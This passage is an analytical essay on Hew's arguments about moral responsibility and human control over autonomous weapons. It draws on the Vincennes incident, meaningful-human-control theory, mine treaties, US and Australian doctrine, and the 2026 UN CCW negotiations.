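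They also point out that responsibility gaps can arise without machines that learn, wherever many people and technical systems depend on each other. Hew's 2016 paper is about such a case.

### The *Vincennes*

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship had some of the most advanced sensors and command systems in the US Navy, but it was not an autonomous weapon. Its crew misidentified the aircraft and decided to fire.

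Hew draws on the official investigation and an analysis by the psychologist Gary Klein, who listed fifteen problems that led to the disaster. Hew concentrates on three, which concern two mix-ups.

The airliner left Bandar Abbas, an airport shared by civilian and military aircraft, at 10:17 local time, heading towards the ship. The *Vincennes* detected it by radar and interrogated it with a system called identification friend or foe, which sends out a coded signal and reads the codes that aircraft send back. The reply was a code that civilian aircraft generally use. At 10:20 the system reported a different code, one that Iranian military aircraft regularly used, and the crew classified the contact accordingly. This second reply did not come from the airliner, but it appeared beside the airliner's symbol because of how the crew's display was set up, so the screen showed an approaching Iranian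 military aircraft that did not exist. Klein's explanation is that the system was still interrogating the area around the airport and picked up a military aircraft there. Hew calls this plausible speculation, and nobody has officially confirmed it.

The other mix-up involved a track number. The *Vincennes* had labelled the airliner 4474, while the *Sides*, a frigate sailing with it, had labelled the airliner 4131. When the two tracks were merged, the airliner kept the number 4131. At 10:22, with the airliner less than 20 nautical miles away, the captain, Will Rogers, asked, "What is 4474 doing?" By then 4474 belonged to another aircraft, which was descending and gaining speed over the Gulf of Oman. At least one crew member seems to have typed in 4474 and read off the result. Hew thinks this arguably led the crew to believe that the approaching aircraft was descending towards them.

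### The commander in the Chinese Room

Hew uses the case to argue that, to be a moral agent, a commander must deal with information at the level of meaning and be able to find out whether the symbols on the display are true.

The meaning condition comes from the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, a 1980 thought experiment. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a closed room. Cards with Chinese symbols arrive through a slot, and an English rulebook tells him which cards to send back. His replies make sense to people outside, but he understands none of them. Searle concluded that a computer could likewise give all the right answers without having a mind. Hew puts a commander in the room, with a tactical display in place of the incoming cards and a control panel in place of the outgoing ones. A commander who follows a rule like "if this symbol enters the circle, set the flag to true" without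 thinking about what the symbol stands for is doing the same thing as the man. Hew says this can't count as moral agency, because then a mousetrap would have it too.

The comparison goes too far. The man in the room does not understand Chinese, but he has a mind, and he could stop and ask what the cards are for. A commander knows much more, including that the symbols stand for aircraft and that pressing a key may kill people. Hew would do better to say that such a commander may not understand what she is doing in a particular case. That can excuse her without implying that she is like a mousetrap.

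The checking condition is more persuasive. A video camera extends human sight, but a radar display shows an inference that an object is there. Hew requires that the commander be able to confirm that the sensor works and that the crew is using it in conditions where trials or simulations have shown it to be reliable. He compares this with Aristotle's remark that people punish a drunk man for his ignorance because he had the power not to get drunk. Commanders are accountable for a mistake if they could have checked and did not, but not if the system gave them no way to check.

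Hew does not show that Rogers lost his moral agency. He first hypothesised that the design of the ship's command centre made Rogers and his team handle symbols mindlessly, but found that diagnosing this would require solving the problem of other minds. He settled for the claim that meaning was lost as information passed between people and machines. On Hew's reading, Rogers was thinking about meaning, since by "4474" he meant the approaching aircraft, and the failure came when someone treated his question as four digits. Hew also does not establish that the crew had no way to check what the display showed.

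### Where the commander's responsibility goes

Hew says that if a system deprived a commander of moral agency, responsibility might pass to the people who designed, authorised and built the system. But he knows of no established procedure for dividing responsibility among them, and he calls the question open. He also notes that ethics has ways to deny that someone is a moral agent but none to affirm it, so it is unclear what would restore the commander's responsibility.

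This is a large concession from someone who had argued that people always keep full responsibility, but it doesn't contradict the 2014 paper, which never said that the responsible person had to be the commander. In many cases the designers would be to blame instead. Hew compares the reused track number to a well-known programming error, in which a program keeps using an address after something else has taken it over. Designers who knew of that danger and ignored it would be at fault, though Hew does not investigate whether this system's designers did.

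In other cases, none of the people involved might be responsible. The number changed because two ships combined their tracks, and a fault of that kind can arise between components that each work as intended. Designers also rely on specifications and test results that they cannot always check. If having no way to check excuses the commander, it may excuse some designers as well. In that case, Hew's conditions make it harder to find a responsible person, because they add an excuse to the ones Sparrow had already described.

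Commanders who take advice from AI are in a similar position, because when a program labels a vehicle as hostile, they also see its inference only as a symbol. In an arrangement Miller describes, an AI system searches a large wooded area and proposes a camouflaged vehicle as a target. A human analyst then studies close-up images of the vehicle, the commander accepts the analyst's judgement, and the operator attacks. Studying the images lets the analyst check the target without relying on the AI's label, though Miller warns that analysts must be able to resist relying too heavily on the system's selections. On Hew's account, if the target turns out to be wrong, an analyst who had the time and the images but approved it without looking is to blame. If the army allows only ten seconds for each target, whoever set that limit is mainly to blame.

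The advice may also contain a moral judgement that the commander did not make. Miller writes that the Israeli military seems to use AI targeting systems in Gaza under a very permissive rule about how many civilians an attack on one person may endanger. The people who chose that rule made the judgement, not the machine, and they can be asked to defend it.

In Miller's hardest case, only an automated weapon can stop a single attacker close to civilians in time. The operator can physically override the weapon but has no time to judge whether to. Miller holds the commanders who jointly decided to deploy it responsible for the result, good or bad. Unlike the operator, they had time to consider what might go wrong.

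## What Hew's view asks of human control and defence doctrine

Miller's last case depends on how much time a person has to intervene. Hew had been writing about that since 2006, eight years before his main paper on moral agency. His early work considers how long an armed force can reasonably leave a machine to run alone.

### Time between references to a human

In his 2006 report for the Department of Defence, Hew measures a system's autonomy as the time between its requests for human input. A word processor's find-and-replace command, which requires the user to confirm each match, has an autonomy of less than five seconds. A Mars rover has an autonomy of more than twenty minutes on average, because of the signal delay. "Replace all" and a land mine both have infinite autonomy, because neither requests input once a person has activated it.

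Autonomy in this sense doesn't require intelligence. Hew uses a second quantity, awareness, for how much information about its surroundings a system uses. A mine with a pressure pad uses one bit. Aegis, the American naval air defence system, uses megabytes of radar tracks. Aegis has a mode called Auto Special, which lets it fire without referring back once the captain has switched it on. Hew therefore gives both weapons infinite autonomy, and compares how each fared in two settings:

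| Weapon | Awareness | Situation | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land mine | 1 bit | First World War, 1917 | Yes, armies used it in combat |
| Land mine | 1 bit | Conventional forces, 1997 | No, for states that signed the ban |
| Aegis | Megabytes | Mass bomber raids over open ocean, 1984 | Yes, though untested in combat |
| Aegis | Megabytes | Coastal waters and peacekeeping, 2004 | No, given the *Vincennes* incident |

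Hew concludes that we should ask whether a system has enough awareness to be left alone for a given time in a given situation, and that it is a mistake to ask whether it "is" autonomous. By "situation" he mainly means how severe the consequences of the system's actions could be. This is a useful correction to debates that treat autonomy as a single threshold. But the last column of the table records what armed forces and governments accepted at the time, not what they should have accepted.

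The evidence for the last row is also odd. The crew of the *Vincennes* themselves decided to fire, so the disaster is weak evidence about the automatic mode. It is better evidence that having a person make the final decision does not make up for a misleading display.

Hew's measure of autonomy changes between his papers. In 2006 he measured how long a machine can run without human input, which made Aegis's autonomy infinite. *The Blind Spot in Robot-Enabled Warfare* (2010) measures how long people actually leave the machine between checks, which puts Aegis's autonomy "on the order of minutes". The later measure is more useful for questions of responsibility because it separates a weapon that a captain can switch off from a mine that its owner may never visit again.

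### People on the loop

The 2010 article defines a "killer robot" as a machine that completes the path from sensor to weapon by itself. On this definition, mines and improvised bombs that their victims set off are already killer robots. Other writers had objected that a mine is only triggered, whereas a robot decides. Hew replies that this distinction would exclude every robot that people supervise, however sophisticated. He separately classifies "self-supervising" robots, which can inspect and rewrite their own programs, and in 2010 he knew of no working example. His mousetrap argument of 2014 also starts from the premise that a complicated trigger is not a decision.

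Hew criticises Western armed forces for using robots to gain distance but not time. The pilot of a Predator drone may sit thousands of kilometres away and still have to watch its video continuously. Hew calls this "fighting-in-the-now" and thinks machines are better at it, while people are better at working out in advance what to do if a target appears. He therefore recommends human supervision "at maximum possible autonomy", with commanders on the loop, programming and overseeing the machine, rather than in the loop, managing its every action. He also wants their oversight to be effective, partly to control the risk to civilians.

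Those two aims conflict, since a longer interval between checks leaves more time for the facts to change. In the invented tractor case, the farmer came back during the aircraft's two-hour search. A ten-minute search might have spared him but missed the armoured column. Hew offers no method for setting the interval beyond the general test of 2006.

Hew suggests drawing on commanders' experience with mission command, the army practice of deciding how much freedom to give subordinates. He thinks the decision to use a robot is at least as difficult. The comparison leaves out that a lieutenant can be blamed for abusing that freedom, while on Hew's later view a robot cannot, so a commander who delegates to a robot has nobody below her to share the blame.

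### Two readings of Hew

Hew makes his most direct statement about control in a forum post for the Australian Army Research Centre. He repeats that the robot holds zero responsibility, and adds that command and control systems must let "the responsible humans" carry out their responsibilities effectively. He includes both the robot's builders and the soldier who uses it in this group. Hew describes all of them as on the loop, which stretches the term, because an engineer who finished work on a classifier years ago isn't supervising anything.

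An army could use Hew's work to support either of two opposite policies. If people are responsible whatever the machine does, the army might conclude that accountability is secure and that it needs no rule about human control. It might instead conclude that it owes those people the means to control what they will have to answer for.

Taken alone, the 2014 argument is compatible with the first policy. Hew's criterion is whether a weapon's rules can be traced back to people, regardless of whether those people can still watch the weapon or stop it. The criterion therefore applies in the same way to a forgotten mine and an aircraft under constant supervision.

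Hew's other texts support the second policy. He calls for effective oversight in the 2010 article and makes it a design requirement in the forum post. In the 2016 paper he goes further, arguing that a commander may lose her moral agency if her system gives her no way to check its symbols. If a lack of control can excuse people, an army can't justify withholding control by saying that they will be responsible anyway.

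The second reading is therefore better, but it yields a fairly weak rule. It doesn't require a person to approve each attack, a requirement Hew plainly didn't want. He also doesn't say how much oversight counts as effective, or what an army should do when nobody can exercise it. The obvious answer is not to use the weapon, which would bring him close to Sparrow's position in those cases.

### Meaningful human control

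Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on the harm weapons cause, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. It was responding to governments that promised human control without saying what it involved. In a 2016 briefing for the group, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes argued that pressing a fire button because a computer indicates a target, without understanding the situation, is not control in any substantial sense. Hew made much the same point that year with his commander in the Chinese Room.

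Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave the phrase a philosophical definition in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They adapted an account of free will by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, for whom a person controls an action if it comes from a mechanism that is responsive to reasons and is the person's own. From this they derive two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system must be able to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings.
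- **Tracing:** it must be possible to trace what the system does to at least one person involved in its design or use who can understand what it is capable of, and who can also understand that others may justifiably hold her responsible for its effects.

A land mine fails the tracking condition. The soldier who laid it had reasons to stop an enemy patrol, and those reasons don't apply to a child who walks there after the war, but the mine works the same way for both. More data would not necessarily help, because a weapon could process gigabytes of images and still miss the one fact that mattered to its users. Hew's test of sufficient awareness is aimed at a similar problem, but counting bits measures how much information a machine uses, not whether it is the right information.

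Tracing looks like Hew's method of following rules back to people, but it requires a person who understands the weapon. An engineer who knew the weapon's error rates might satisfy the tracing condition, but a photographer whose picture of a tank entered the training data could not if she knew nothing about the weapon. The condition also applies in advance. If nobody involved in a project understands the weapon it produced, Hew's procedure still identifies the people responsible, whereas Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would say that the weapon is not under meaningful human control and that its makers should change the design or train someone properly.

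Their account supplies much of what the forum post lacks. Like the post, though, it doesn't set the interval between checks, and tracking is a matter of degree, so governments could accept both conditions and still disagree about a particular weapon. Neither condition requires a human veto over each attack, so both allow Hew's supervisor on the loop.

### Two treaties on mines

Hew's 2006 report also suggests that future arms control treaties should limit a weapon's effects, during and after a conflict, and not its capacity to attack automatically. He compares Hague Convention VIII of 1907, which regulates naval mines, with the Ottawa Convention of 1997, which bans anti-personnel mines. The Hague rules forbid unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them stops controlling them. Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose.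 Hew thinks this approach will last longer because it targets the consequences of failure. The Ottawa ban covers mines designed to explode from the "presence, proximity or contact of a person", and he fears that it will block future weapons that discriminate better.

The contrast is less sharp than Hew suggests, because a limit of one hour after human control ends is a limit on autonomy by his own measure. His worry about the Ottawa treaty also applies to fewer weapons than it seems to. The treaty covers munitions placed under, on or near the ground, so it would not apply to the aircraft in the tractor example, and it allows mines that a soldier sets off by command.

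Supporters of the ban argue first from the harm mines do. According to the treaty's preamble, mines were killing or maiming hundreds of people every week, mostly civilians and especially children, and hindered reconstruction and the return of refugees for years after soldiers laid them. Campaigners refused an exception for "smart" mines that switch themselves off, since such a mine can't tell a soldier from a child while it is active. A complete ban is also easier to enforce than a rule about acceptable effects, which people would dispute after each death, because inspectors can establish how a mine works before it hurts anyone.

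None of this depends on a responsibility gap, which is part of Sparrow's objection to these mines. Someone could agree with Hew that the people who made, ordered and laid a mine are responsible for it and still support the ban, because knowing who is responsible does not protect people who later walk across the field.

The evidence for Hew's prediction about which treaty would last is mixed. The Hague rules did not stop the belligerents of two world wars from mining the seas on an enormous scale. The Ottawa Convention has proved less durable than its supporters hoped, since Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice in 2025 that they were leaving. But these states left because they feared a Russian attack, not because the treaty was holding back more discriminating weapons.

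Autonomous weapons raise the same choice. In a working paper for talks in August 2026, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC 2026) asked for a ban on autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly. It would restrict other autonomous weapons to military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, as opposed to a school that soldiers are using as a barracks. The proposed ban resembles the Ottawa approach. Neither the ban nor the restriction would have saved the farmer, because the aircraft was looking for armour and made a mistake.

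### American and Australian rules

The main American document is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense reissued in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a human in the loop. One of its categories is operator-supervised weapons, whose operators can stop an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable. This is close to Hew's supervision on the loop. The directive exempts some of these weapons from senior review when they defend crewed ships or bases against sudden, large-scale attacks. It does not cover mines, although Hew considers them robots.

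The directive also requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand, with feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. This requirement is the closest American doctrine comes to the rule in Hew's forum post.

Under the directive, people who authorise, direct or operate the weapons must do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war. The directive covers designers less directly. Development teams must meet demanding testing standards, and the directive applies the department's ethical principles for AI. Under those principles, the department's personnel remain responsible for developing AI as well as for using it, but the engineer who trained the classifier may well work for a contractor instead.

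These rules may soon change. Tan's report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), relays a *Washington Post* account of a national security memorandum that President Trump signed in June 2026. The memorandum ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days, but the government had published no new version by late September.

Australia's 2019 paper for the UN talks, *Australia's System of Control and Applications for Autonomous Weapon Systems*, treats control as a series of measures that starts with law and design, continues through testing, training and limits on use, and ends with a review after the attack. The person who launches the weapon is therefore only one of the people involved in control, who also include its designers. This arrangement suits Hew's view that many people contribute to what a machine does. It also carries a risk he recognised,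 that nobody can say how much responsibility each person bears.

*A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (2021), by Kate Devitt and colleagues, is a report from Hew's own organisation, the Defence Science and Technology Group, and does not state official policy. It grew out of a 2019 workshop in Canberra and groups the issues under responsibility, governance, trust, law and traceability. The question under responsibility is who is responsible for the AI. The report proposes a checklist, a risk matrix and, for larger projects, a plan in which the contractor explains how it will meet legal and ethical requirements. The plan therefore covers outside engineers, whom the American principle may not cover. But it creates duties before anything goes wrong, and doesn't by itself settle who is responsible for a death.

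### The UN talks in 2026

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 parties, restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Its expert group on lethal autonomous weapons spent three years on a draft text. The December 2025 version, CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), says that states, parties to a conflict and individuals are responsible "for their decisions", since "responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines". The group was to consider this responsibility across the weapon's entire life cycle. Designers are individuals and design is part of the life cycle, so the wording can include them, but only as far as existing international law applies to them.

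That sentence states Hew's conclusion almost exactly, but people on every side accept it, so it isn't evidence of his influence. They disagree about what follows from it. Russia, the United States and others oppose new binding rules because they say existing law suffices, according to Reuters (2026), while other states want new rules to close supposed accountability gaps. In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), Stop Killer Robots welcomes the sentence about machines but insists that accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. Both policies that one could draw from Hew therefore have counterparts in Geneva, although even the opponents of a treaty don't reject human control outright. In September, Russia called human control important and wanted each state to choose its form, according to a transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

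The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, told the parties that the agreed elements included a requirement of control and human judgment, and measures on responsibility and accountability. The word "meaningful" was losing support by then, and UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists an event that week with "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title. Türkiye said that the references to control set no new legal standard and should not be read as requiring constant direct human control, according to a United Nations transcript.

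The United States and Russia had also forced the removal of a requirement for people to review targets that AI had selected, according to the *Washington Post* story relayed by IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). Tan adds that they struck out language requiring the systems to work predictably and reliably. Under Hew's second reading these are serious losses, because a commander can hardly carry out her responsibilities without a chance to check the target or grounds for trusting the machine that chose it.

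When the parties met again in November to decide what to do with the report, the ICRC warned them in *Autonomous weapons* (2026) to act now to preserve meaningful human control. A clear majority initially backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, but the convention works by consensus. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal was scaled back over a night of closed talks. Russia objected to the word "negotiate" and to any mention of prohibitions and restrictions. On the morning of 21 November the parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling what it will contain or whether it will be binding.
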